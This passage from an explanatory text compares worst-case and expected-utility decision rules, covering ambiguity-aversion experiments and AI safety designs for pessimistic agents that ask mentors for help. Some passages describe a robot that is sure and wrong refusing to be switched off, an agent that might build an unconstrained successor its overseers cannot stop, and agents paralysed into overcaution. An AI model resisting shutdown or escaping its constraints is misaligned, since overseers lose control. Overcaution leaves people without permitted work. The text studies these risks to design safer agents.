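If worst-case rules were always a handicap, agents that use them should die out when they compete with expected-utility maximisers. Galeazzi and Rich tested this in simulations where agents moved around a grid containing 400 randomly generated decision problems or games and collected payoffs for 50 rounds. The worst-performing tenth then died, and the types that had collected the most were the most likely to replace them. Each version had 100 runs of up to 500 generations.

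In single-agent problems, minimax-regret agents usually took over when there were three actions, and expected-utility maximisers usually did when there were five or seven. Maxmin agents did badly in these problems. They did better in randomly generated two-player games, but expected-utility maximisers were still the strongest type overall. In games that reward both players for choosing the same action, either maxmin or minimax-regret agents always took over.

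The model's design partly explains why expected-utility maximisers rarely survived. Agents with the same rule and hypothesis set choose the same action, whereas each expected-utility maximiser drew its own probabilities at random from the set and often chose differently from the others. But they still rarely survived when they all had the same probabilities. Galeazzi and Rich found that they often coordinated on worse outcomes. For example, two people might meet in the bathroom because each expects the other to go there, when they could have met at the bar.

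These agents never learn from experience how the others behave. A real expected-utility maximiser would soon notice where everyone was meeting and change its estimate. The simulated agents also can't make threats or design contracts, so their survival is weak evidence about whether someone could deliberately exploit a worst-case agent.

A decision rule can also survive competition without producing good results. In the Stag Hunt with no information about the other player, some expected-utility maximisers hunt stag. They usually hunt alone and earn less than 1 on average, so they tend to die out. Hare hunters replace them, although everyone would be better off if they all hunted stag.

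## Experiments on people's attitudes to unknown probabilities

Ellsberg reported that many of the people who made his pair of choices were "eminently reasonable" and insisted on choosing that way. If he was right, a theory that implies they are irrational needs further justification, and a designer has at least one reason to build the same attitude into an AI agent. Later experiments complicate this argument because they show that ambiguity aversion, though real, is usually mild and depends heavily on the bet, and that some people prefer unknown odds.

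### Gains, losses and long shots

A typical experiment offers a choice between a bet on an urn with a known mix of colours and a bet on an urn with an unknown mix. Most early experiments used Ellsberg's kind of bet, with a moderate chance of winning a prize. Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen surveyed the literature in 2015, including studies of other bets. They found that people tend to avoid unknown odds when they have a moderate chance of winning or a small chance of losing, and to seek them when they have a small chance of winning or a moderate chance of losing.

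The experiments behind this pattern differed in many ways besides the bets, so Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, tested 501 people with a single design. Each participant picked a personal colour before learning anything about the task. They then chose between a bag of 100 chips with a known mix of colours and a bag whose mix neither they nor the experimenters knew. When there were two possible colours, participants had no reason to think the chance of drawing their own colour was higher or lower than 50%. When there were ten, the equivalent figure was 10%. Each participant saw only one kind of bet. The table shows how many chose the unknown bag, first among all participants and then among the minority whose later answers were clearly not neutral.

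| Bet | Chose unknown bag (everyone) | Chose unknown bag (not neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 38.9% | 15.4% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 57.7% | 71.4% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 47.9% | 64.7% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63.0% | 28.0% |

The right-hand column matches the survey's pattern, but it covers only 17 to 26 people per bet. Across all the bets, between 63% and 82% of participants were neutral or nearly neutral toward the unknown probabilities. Even for the classic bet, the median participant showed at most a mild dislike of the unknown bag, treating it as equivalent to a known 48% chance of winning.

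The last row matters most for AI safety because it covers unlikely losses, which a cautious agent is supposed to handle. Most participants took the unknown bag there, but most of those with a clear attitude avoided it, so you could cite this experiment as evidence either that people prefer unknown probabilities when a loss is unlikely or that they avoid them.

These figures may also understate aversion. Kocher and colleagues paid participants for one randomly selected part of the experiment. Someone who considers all their choices together can use that random selection to hedge, as with Raiffa's coin. According to later work by Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li, paying this way roughly halves measured ambiguity aversion.

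### Thirty countries and a lot of noise

Craig Fox and Amos Tversky argued in 1995 that much of people's aversion to unknown odds comes from comparing bets side by side. A bet with unknown odds looks bad next to one with known odds, but the aversion fades when people consider the bet alone. If they are right, it would be odd to treat the aversion as a considered view about unknown probabilities, since the probabilities are just as unknown when there is no other bet to compare.

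l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the charts*, avoided the direct comparison. They had 2,939 students in 30 countries value bets on a transparent urn and, in a separate block, bets on an opaque one. Each urn held eight balls. The transparent urn had one of each number from 1 to 8, while in the opaque urn some numbers could be missing and others repeated. For each bet, the researchers found the sure amount of money that a student considered equally good. They then calculated an ambiguity premium:

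(sure amount for the known bet − sure amount for the unknown bet) / (best payoff − worst payoff)

A student with a premium of 0.10 would give up the equivalent of 10 percentage points of winning probability to avoid the opaque urn. For gains, the average premium was about 0.08, and students in every country were averse on average. For losses, the aversion was less than half as strong, and there was none in a few countries. Students were therefore averse even without a side-by-side choice, although they valued both urns and could remember the first when valuing the second.

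The premium also changed with the odds. Aversion was weakest for unlikely gains and strongest for likely ones, while for losses it was strongest when they were unlikely and weakest when they were likely. Researchers call this pattern insensitivity, meaning that people treat vague odds as closer to fifty-fifty than they should. They overestimate a vague one-in-eight chance, for example, which makes a possible gain more attractive and a possible loss more worrying. Insensitivity explains much of the survey's pattern without assuming a general preference for caution. It is also a poor model for an AI agent, because an agent that pulls every vague probability towards one half will give too much weight to unlikely dangers and too little to likely ones.

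Individual differences were very hard to explain. The best model l'Haridon and colleagues built from characteristics such as sex, age, grades and subject of study explained about 3% of the variation between people. Features of the bets explained 19% of the remaining variation for gains and about 10% for losses, whereas they explained roughly three quarters when the same people valued bets with known odds. One reason is that the premium is the difference between two noisy answers, so it contains the errors in both.

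Other measurements look more stable. *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments*, for example, reports that in a representative sample of investors, a person's ambiguity aversion was highly correlated across a familiar share, two stock indices and a cryptocurrency. But the link to behaviour outside the laboratory is modest. In *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, people with more insensitivity were less likely to own shares or a private business, while aversion was only weakly related to owning shares.

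### People who dislike unknown odds also struggle with two-stage odds

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested whether ambiguity aversion is really about unknown probabilities. He offered 142 people bets on four urns, each holding ten red or black balls:

- **Urn 1** held five of each colour.
- **Urn 2** had an unknown mix.
- **Urn 3** had a number of red balls drawn at random from 0 to 10, each equally likely.
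- **Urn 4** was equally likely to be all red or all black.

Participants chose a colour to bet on and named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The bets on urns 1, 3 and 4 all have a 50% chance of winning, but those on urns 3 and 4 are decided in two stages, which economists call a compound lottery. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities correctly and cares only about the chance of winning should ask the same price for all three.

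Only 23 people asked the same price for all three known urns, and 22 of them also asked that price for the unknown urn. Of the 119 who didn't price the known urns equally, 113 also priced the unknown urn differently from the fifty-fifty one. Raising the prize from 2 to 20 Canadian dollars in a second round with 38 of the participants didn't change the conclusion.

Most of these people treated a two-stage gamble with known probabilities differently from a one-stage gamble with identical odds, so their behavior wasn't specific to unknown probabilities. Maxmin expected utility in its usual form doesn't predict this, because it reduces to expected utility when every probability is known. *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle* suggests a similar conclusion, since participants who learned more about the odds didn't violate the principle any less.

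It would be too quick to conclude that ambiguity aversion is just bad arithmetic. Halevy found two different ways of pricing the compound lotteries, about equally common, and one of them would make good sense in a different setting. Suppose you will bet on red twice from the same urn, with the first ball put back. The three known urns now differ:

| Urn | No wins | One win | Two wins |
|---|---|---|---|
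| 1 (five of each) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 (random number of red) | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 (all red or all black) | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Every row averages one win, but the results become more spread out, so a risk-averse person should prefer urn 1 to urn 3 and urn 3 to urn 4. Halevy and Vincent Feltkamp suggested that people learn habits from such bundles of related risks and carry those habits into experiments where they bet only once.

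### Fifty portfolios each

Most of these studies ask each person a handful of questions and assume the answers come from a stable preference. If someone answers inconsistently, the inconsistency may show up in a model as ambiguity aversion. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Ever since Ellsberg*, using data from an earlier experiment in which 154 people each made 50 investment decisions.

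In each round, a participant divided a budget among three securities. Each security paid off in one of three states, and its price varied from round to round. One state had a known probability of 1/3. The other two had unknown probabilities that added to 2/3, as in Ellsberg's urn. Buying equal amounts of the securities for those two states removed exposure to the unknown odds, so participants could choose how much ambiguity to accept. Another 168 people had done the same task knowing that each state had a probability of 1/3.

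The researchers scored consistency with the critical cost-efficiency index. Suppose someone buys portfolio A in one round, when B would have cost 95% of the budget. In another round they buy B, when A would have cost 90% of the budget. Each time they passed up a portfolio they could have bought with money to spare, so no fixed ranking in which more is better can explain both choices. If both budgets shrink to just under 95%, B is no longer affordable in the first round and the contradiction disappears. The score is therefore 0.95, meaning that inconsistency may have cost this person up to 5% of the budget. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

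The same method can test a particular theory by finding how far the budgets must shrink before that theory fits every choice. Dembo and colleagues did this for a sequence of increasingly strict theories:

| What the theory requires | Share of people scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Preferences that may use several probability distributions | 68.2% |
| Preferences based on one probability distribution | 44.8% |
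| Expected utility | 28.6% |

The first two theories also require people to prefer better odds of a larger payoff, and all three treat the two uncertain states alike.

Unknown odds didn't make people less consistent. The median score for basic consistency was 0.964, against 0.968 in the experiment with known odds. Scores for expected utility were also statistically indistinguishable between the two groups, but the theory fitted many people poorly in both experiments, so this result gives it limited support.

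In the experiment with known odds, most of the departure from expected utility came from choices that no sensible theory fits, such as buying more of the pricier of two securities that were equally likely to pay out. With unknown odds, allowing for several probability distributions explained much more of the departure. A more flexible theory always fits at least as well, so the researchers also simulated people who used a single distribution but made random errors. The extra flexibility improved the fit more for real participants than for simulated ones, which suggests that the real participants were responding to ambiguity and not just making mistakes.

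To see how strong the response was, the researchers fitted a version of alpha-maxmin. Let L be the lower of the two payoffs in the uncertain states, H the higher one, and K the payoff in the state with known odds. A portfolio's score is

(2/3) · α · u(L) + (1/3) · u(K) + (2/3) · (1 − α) · u(H)

With α = 1/2, this is expected utility with equal probabilities. As α approaches 1, it becomes maxmin expected utility with a hypothesis set that contains every possible split of the unknown probability. The best-fitting α was just above 1/2 on average and below 0.65 for nearly everyone. Values of α near 1 fitted very badly, with an average consistency score of about 0.65 or less.

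A full worst-case rule with a small hypothesis set can produce the same behaviour. A person with α = 0.55 puts a weight of about 0.37 on the worse uncertain state and 0.30 on the better one. A maxmin agent that thinks each state's probability lies between 0.30 and 0.37 would make identical choices. We therefore can't tell from the data whether people are mildly cautious about a wide range of probabilities or extremely cautious about a narrow one. In either case, the typical participant is far less cautious than an agent that guards against everything it can't rule out.

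Participants differed widely. The worst-case-weighted model fitted 66 people (42.9%) better, the single-distribution theory fitted 69 (44.8%) better, and the two tied for the other 19. One participant bought nearly equal amounts of the two uncertain securities in almost every round. For this person, expected utility scored 0.66 and the worst-case-weighted model scored 0.85. Another put nearly everything into the cheapest security each time, and expected utility scored 0.99. The 69 people whom the single-distribution theory fitted better were not all expected-utility maximisers. The theory also allows people to give extra weight to low payoffs in any state, including the one with known odds.

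Such differences matter when people trade. In experimental asset markets that Peter Bossaerts and colleagues reported in 2010, sufficiently ambiguity-averse traders refused to hold an ambiguous portfolio over a range of prices. They still influenced prices, because other traders had to bear the risk they refused. A cautious minority can therefore affect a market even when most traders are nearly neutral to ambiguity.

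### Do people change their minds?

One way to test whether ambiguity aversion is a simple mistake is to explain the problem to people and see whether they change their choices. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran this kind of test on the sure-thing principle in 1974. They showed 29 people an argument against their choices and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to violate the principle. The choices were hypothetical. This result also comes from a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais in which all the probabilities are known, so it is better evidence about the principle than about ambiguity.

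When other researchers repeated the test with 147 people and real money, about 41% violated the principle before reading the arguments, and about the same share did afterward. The rate barely changed because nearly equal numbers of people switched in each direction. Of the 60 people who had violated the principle, 32 switched to obeying it, while 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it were persuaded to violate it.

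When asked about the principle in the abstract, 83% of participants in a 2022 experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck said they wanted their choices to satisfy it. Three quarters of those people then broke it. When they saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices and 16% gave up the principle. So people seem to find the principle more attractive as a general rule than when they look at a particular bet.

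In *Ambiguity Attitudes*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2012) paired participants who had made different choices on Ellsberg bets and let them argue about the bets. In some sessions, they paid a little extra if the two agreed afterwards, but too little to justify switching unless the other person had been convincing. Ambiguity-neutral participants persuaded many partners who had sought ambiguity or chosen inconsistently. They had no clear success with ambiguity-averse partners, but there were few of them.

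### Mistake, or experience with better-informed opponents?

The previous section gave a good reason to distrust bets offered by someone who may know the odds. Perhaps participants in laboratory experiments are wary for the same reason, since the experimenter has filled the urn and would save money if the participants lost.

Charness and colleagues found some support for the idea that people avoid unknown probabilities because they suspect the bet is rigged. Their 272 main participants bet on the colour of a slip of paper, knowing how many slips were red but not how many were green or blue. When participants could bet on any colour, about 60% were neutral to ambiguity, 8.1% were averse to it, 11.8% sought it, and 19.5% followed no coherent pattern. Aversion was significantly more common when participants couldn't choose between green and blue. A free choice protects participants against rigging,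 because the experimenter can't know which of the two colours to leave out.

Suspicion can't fully explain why people avoid unknown odds. In a pilot by l'Haridon and colleagues, letting students choose the winning numbers made no difference. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, everybody picked their own colour, yet most people still preferred the known bag for the classic bet. Suspicious people should also avoid unknown odds on long shots and losses, since an experimenter who wanted to cheat would cheat on those bets too, but people often seek unknown odds there.

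The view that these choices are errors has better support as an account of laboratory behaviour. It fits people's trouble with compound lotteries, their tendency towards fifty-fifty, and the plans in the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues that did worse than an available alternative. It doesn't fit the orderly way participants in the portfolio experiment responded to ambiguity over 50 decisions, or the fact that some people stand by their choices after hearing the arguments. The two readings are also less opposed than they look, because a habit can be sensible in general and mistaken in a particular case.

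### What a designer can take from this

These experiments cannot show whether an AI agent ought to be ambiguity-averse, because most people could be making the same mistake. They do weaken the argument that a worst-case rule is right because sensible people already follow one. Many people are close to neutral about ambiguity, and hardly any act as if only the worst case mattered.

An agent that acts for a particular person could adopt that person's attitude to unknown probabilities, but this would change very little if the person resembled the typical participant. In the untested-change example, an alpha-maxmin agent makes the same choices with α = 0.55 as with α = 0.50. Copying an unusually cautious person could change a lot, but the answers are so noisy that a short questionnaire would be an unreliable way to identify such a person.

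These experiments are also limited by their small stakes. The largest loss was about €20, and it came out of money the experimenters had just given participants. People who are not bothered by an unknown chance of losing that amount may feel very differently about an unknown chance of deleting a hospital's records.

The reasons for people's attitudes to unknown probabilities may be more useful to an agent's designer than the attitudes themselves. If wariness makes sense because the other side may know more, an agent should be warier of a bet someone else has chosen than of a guess about the weather. If it makes sense because many risks are taken together, the number of copies of the agent matters. Suppose a thousand copies each run the same untested change. With a known failure rate of 0.15 and independent failures, about 150 of them fail. If the rate is instead 0.05 with probability 5/7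 and 0.40 with probability 2/7, the average is still 150, but the actual number will be around 50 or 400. An expected-utility maximiser that is risk-averse about the total damage would be more cautious in the second case, without using a worst-case rule.

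## A pessimistic learner that can ask for help

In the examples so far, someone gave the agent its hypothesis set. An agent that learns for itself has to work out from experience which hypotheses to take seriously, and getting that experience can be dangerous. Researchers usually study this problem with reinforcement learners, which try actions, observe the results and look for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time.

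### Why thorough exploration leads into traps

An agent can miss the best option if it never tries anything new, but if it tries everything, it will eventually do something it can't undo. This problem doesn't arise in much of the theory, which assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop that assumption. They study agents that are sure to end up acting optimally, given the situation they have reached, in any environment a computer could simulate. They prove that for any event, either it happens or the agent eventually loses any real chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so limited that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried.

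The proof is easy to follow. Suppose the agent has tried a risky manoeuvre ten times and given up on it. Nothing it has seen rules out an environment in which the eleventh try brings maximum reward forever. An agent that must end up acting optimally in that environment too can't give up, so it tries again, and goes on trying without end. If each try has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 5,000 tries is below 1%. (The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't already offer near-maximal reward forever, because then the agent would have nothing left to look for.)

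This result doesn't apply to an expected-utility maximiser, because it can decide that exploring isn't worthwhile. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another action gives nothing until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. At the start, the second action is worth trying. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is down to 1 in 103, and the agent should stick with the safe action. But such an agent can also give up too soon, and whether it avoids traps depends on its prior.

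Cohen and colleagues therefore left the exploring to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, hands over control when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions, and otherwise maximises expected reward. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that took away 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over about 7% of its steps and collected more reward than the mentor and three thorough explorers. The explorers kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee can still walk into a trap while it is in control if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

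### The agent, step by step

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, dealt with that gap by adding a worst-case rule. Their agent starts with a list of world models, which can be infinitely long. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history and the agent's next action. The agent gives every model some prior probability and updates by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

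1. It takes world models in order of probability until their total exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. These models are its hypothesis set.
2. It finds the policy (a plan for every possible history) whose lowest value across the set is highest. A policy's value is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Call the result Y.
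3. It draws one world model at random from its beliefs, along with one guess about how the mentor behaves, and works out the value X of letting that mentor act in that world. If X > Y + Z, where Z is a random positive number, it hands the decision to the mentor. It also does so whenever Y = 0.

Suppose an agent that looks after a database has four world models:

| World model | Probability | Value of installing an update | Value of keeping the old version |
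|---|---|---|---|
| The update works well | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The update works slowly | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The update destroys the data | 0.08 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The old version will destroy the data | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0 |

With β = 0.85, the set includes the top two models, and the agent installs the update because its worst case is 0.6. With β = 0.95, the set includes the model in which the update destroys the data, so the agent prefers the old version. With β = 0.99, the set includes all four models. Both options have a worst case of zero, so the agent asks for help.

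It may also ask for help at β = 0.95. If it draws the top model and a mentor who would install the update, X is 0.9 and Y is 0.5, so it asks when Z is below 0.4. Z is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, so that happens one time in five.

As the agent learns, models that predict badly lose probability and drop out of the hypothesis set. Unlike with the untested change, the designer doesn't have to defend a range of probabilities for every question, but still has to defend β and the prior. The agent also reapplies the rule at every step, so it can abandon its plans, as the maxmin agents did with Ellsberg's urn.

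### What the theorems guarantee

Write μ for the true environment, V(π) for the value of policy π in it from the current point on, π_β for the pessimistic policy and π_m for the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1,

lim inf [V(π_β) − V(π_m)] ≥ 0

as time passes. In words, for any margin you choose, however small, there comes a time after which the pessimistic policy never falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin. They also proved that the probability of asking for help tends to zero.

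The safety theorem concerns any event E that a computer can recognise within set limits on time and memory. It bounds the probability that the agent, acting without the mentor, ever causes E for the first time:

P(agent causes E first) ≤ (1 − β) / p(E)

Here p(E) is the prior probability of the true environment's "disaster twin", a world model that behaves exactly like the true environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever.

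The proof also relies on the twin. Until E happens, the twin and the truth make the same predictions, so evidence cannot change the ratio of their probabilities. As long as the twin's probability stays above 1 − β, it must be in the hypothesis set. Any policy that would cause E immediately then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another policy or, if every policy scores zero, asks the mentor.

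This can fail only if misleading evidence pushes the truth's probability, and the twin's with it, too low. The chance that evidence ever divides the truth's probability by k or more is at most 1/k, for the same reason that nobody can expect to profit from a fair game. The twin's probability starts at p(E) and must fall to 1 − β for this to fail, so the chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/p(E).

The designers need to know only roughly how hard the disaster is to recognise, and don't have to define it. In a 2020 forum post with the same title, Cohen gave the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead." The protection covers only events that haven't happened before. Once the mentor has deleted a database, the protection no longer covers deleting databases, although it may still cover deleting the only copy of one. An action that leads to disaster years later counts as a different event,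 which may take too much computation to recognise.

The agent doesn't just copy its mentor. Suppose heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever β is.

These results rest on strong assumptions:

| Assumption | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| The true environment is among the world models (realizability) | All the proofs, including the safety proof, which needs a true model for the twin to copy |
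| The mentor's real policy is among the agent's guesses about the mentor | The proofs that the agent matches the mentor and asks less and less |
| Real rewards always stay above some fixed positive amount | The same two proofs, because the worst case could keep hitting zero; the safety result survives |
| The agent has unlimited computation | The agent itself, except with very simple sets of models; an approximation may lose the guarantees |
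| The mentor is always available and never causes the disaster | Protection in practice, because the theorem allows the mentor to cause E and gives the agent nowhere else to turn |

Realizability is the hardest of these assumptions to accept for an agent in the real world, and other researchers have designed agents that don't require it.

### Paralysis

Without the mentor, the agent at β = 0.99 has no way to rank its two options. For each option, some model in its set predicts disaster, so both score zero. This would still be true if one disaster had a probability of 8% and the other 0.02%, as long as both models were in the set.

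A safe β makes this likely. Suppose the disaster twin has a prior probability of one in a million and the designers want at most a 1% chance that the agent causes the disaster. The bound then requires 1 − β to be at most one in 100 million. At that setting, every world model with a probability above one in 100 million can rule out an action.

Cohen's *Safety cases for Pessimism* discusses the problem and describes a version of the agent that might be trainable. An adversary learns a world model that gives the agent as little reward as possible while fitting the data nearly as well as the best model, and the agent trains inside that model. If the adversary can make every action look disastrous, the agent can't act.

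His first reply is to add data. If the agent has seen an action turn out fine many times, the adversary can't plausibly call it disastrous. This should work for routine actions but can't help with new ones, because no past data can count against a disaster twin whose disaster hasn't happened yet. The safety proof depends on this fact to prevent unprecedented disasters, but the same fact also keeps the agent from unprecedented successes, at least until a mentor goes first.

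Cohen also suggests being pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether the agent is lying, and neutral about the rest. The agent could then ignore theories such as that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. I find no engineering flaw in this, but it requires someone to list the dangers in advance, and avoiding that was the theorem's main attraction.

 Related proposals would make the disastrous models more complicated, and so less probable, which would let the designers lower β.

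His last reply is that an overly pessimistic agent fails gracefully, by doing too little. That is true when waiting is safe, but not in the case of the hospital whose disk is filling up.

With a mentor available, an agent too pessimistic to act on its own constantly asks for help instead. Cohen wrote in the forum post that he didn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also worried in a comment on the post that an agent with a safe β might always defer to the mentor, and then there would be little point in having it.

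The theorem that requests for help fade to zero doesn't settle this, because it doesn't limit how long that takes. With a prior over all computable environments, an agent's confidence that it will never see a bad reward can grow more slowly than any computable function. The agent could therefore ask for help throughout any realistic lifetime and still satisfy the theorem.

Some dependence on the mentor is unavoidable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that without further assumptions, an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, their agent asks when a situation looks unlike those it has asked about before,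 and both its rate of asking and its added risk of catastrophe go to zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends this result to earning reward. The agent needs no prior over world models, but it does need a good measure of similarity, and two situations can look alike while differing in an important detail.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain when its inputs look unfamiliar, so the agent again needs a safe way to do nothing.

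### Asking because the agent is unsure

An expected-utility maximiser can also have good reason to ask. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot whose goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it is uncertain about. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

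Suppose the action is the untested change, worth 100 with probability 0.85 and −200 with probability 0.15, and the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 55 and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person allows the change only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.85 · 100 = 85. The robot gains 30 by leaving the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse if the person chooses rationally, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is Good's theorem about free evidence again, with the person's decision as the evidence.

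The result changes when people make mistakes. If the person makes the right choice with probability r, waiting is worth 85r − 30(1 − r), which is more than 55 only if r is above about 0.74. If the robot puts the chance of failure at 0.01 instead of 0.15, r has to be above 0.98. A robot that is certain what the person wants will defer only to someone who never errs. Sometimes this is right, as when a self-driving car doesn't let a toddler travelling alone switch it off. But a robot that is certain and wrong will also refuse to defer to anyone who sometimes errs.

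*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that learns from people's stated preferences. If the people are imperfectly rational, the robot stays under supervision only if it tracks its uncertainty about what they want instead of relying on a single best guess.

So ordinary uncertainty can produce deference without a worst-case rule, if the agent is as uncertain as it should be. A pessimistic agent has some protection against overconfidence, because even a model it considers unlikely can keep it from acting.

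### A worst case for harm only

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the worst case only to the probability that an action causes harm. The agent can pursue reward in any way, but a separate check, called a guardrail, rejects actions that look too dangerous.

They compare the agent's theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' estimates of harm can hide a correct warning from a minority. Taking the highest estimate avoids this, but it lets any member block an action, however implausible that member's theory is. Their compromise ranks the theories by probability, keeps a theory only if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it, and takes the highest estimate among those kept. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability,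 then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds this estimate.

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the chance of harm under them is 1%, 5% and 60%, respectively. The probability-weighted average is about 5%, so a guardrail that uses this average and rejects anything above 10% allows the action. With α = 0.05, the last theory is included, the estimate is 60%, and the guardrail rejects the action. With α = 0.10, the last theory is excluded and the guardrail allows the action.

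Bengio and colleagues tested this in a game with ten actions and up to 25 turns, in which a reward above a certain level set off an explosion and ended the game. Over 10,000 games for each setting, guardrails with α near 1 allowed frequent explosions. Those with α near 0 rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. Guardrails with intermediate values of α performed much like one that used the average estimate, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

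The guarantee applies only at cautious settings of α. The game began with 1,024 equally likely theories, so 95% assurance requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000. The test is a toy, but it shows that an agent can become paralysed even when the worst case covers only harm. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

### Getting the same caution from an average

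In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent that maximises expected reward and uses no worst-case rule. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent could gain only a little by trying something new but could lose a lot. If the chance of getting −L forever is q, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. The agent hands over to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, so with L = 1,999, a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting −L forever is enough to make it hand over.

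This agent has guarantees like those of the 2020 agent, some of them stronger. It can learn from several mentors, and its total shortfall against the best of them can grow only at a limited rate. For a large enough L, it never causes a recognisable event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event.

Caution still has a price. The expected number of steps on which the agent hands over for safety is at most

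L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and w is the prior probability of the true environment. With L at a billion and γ at 0.99, the limit is 100 billion steps times ln(1/w). The real number could be far smaller, but the formula can't rule out the endless deferring that worried Shah.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that nobody can compute their agent exactly and that it avoids good novelties along with bad ones, including achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. It might also build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who took over the original might be unable to stop the successor. The guarantee would prevent this if a short program could recognise such a successor and no mentor had ever built one, but mentors who write software for a living may build one without noticing.

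## Agents whose models leave out the truth

The safety proof for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which can hand decisions to a mentor, holds only if one of the agent's world models is exactly right. An agent in the real world can't count on having such a model. Its world contains people, other programs and the computer it runs on, so a complete model of that world would have to include a complete model of the agent and everything else. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) calls this problem irreflexivity, meaning that an agent can't hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has.

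A reader of Gelb's post objected that you can sometimes learn which rule is true without being able to compute it. For example, one rule might give the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, and another the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute for big networks. But an agent could learn which rule is true by asking about a fully connected network of 50 points, where the first rule gives 50 and the second gives 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no list of hypotheses that people could write down and an agent could learn from would include an exact description of the universe. That seems right for an agent acting in the wider world, though it may not apply to one that only plays chess.

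### Growing surer of a wrong answer

A wrong model can still be good enough. Gelb's example is an agent that watches coin flips and assumes that the coin has some fixed bias, with every bias equally likely at first. After h heads in n flips, Bayes' rule gives the next flip a chance of heads of

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the agent's estimate settles at 1/2. The agent misses the pattern, but this is the best estimate its hypotheses allow.

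Suppose the flips come as one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling each time. After 20 runs the agent has seen 1,048,575 flips, two thirds of them tails. It is about 97% sure that the chance of tails is within 0.1 percentage points of two thirds. The next 1,048,576 flips are all heads, and the agent keeps favouring tails for the first 349,525 of them. Someone who always predicted a repeat of the last flip would have made 19 mistakes in the first million.

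More data doesn't help, because none of the agent's hypotheses allows the bias to change. Every flip makes the agent more certain about the value of a fixed bias, though the coin doesn't have one. A designer who foresaw the doubling pattern could add it to the agent's hypotheses, but the agent would still have no hypothesis for patterns the designer didn't foresee.

The mistake can also cost money. In another of Gelb's examples, a very good predictor, Omega, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Omega asks the agent one of them. The agent can decline to bet, or it can answer and win $1.10 if it is right or lose $1 if it is wrong. An agent that thinks Omega's choice of question doesn't depend on its answers expects to gain 5 cents by answering. But Omega picks a question the agent will get wrong whenever there is one. The agent therefore wins only if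 it would be right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, and it loses 47.5 cents on average.

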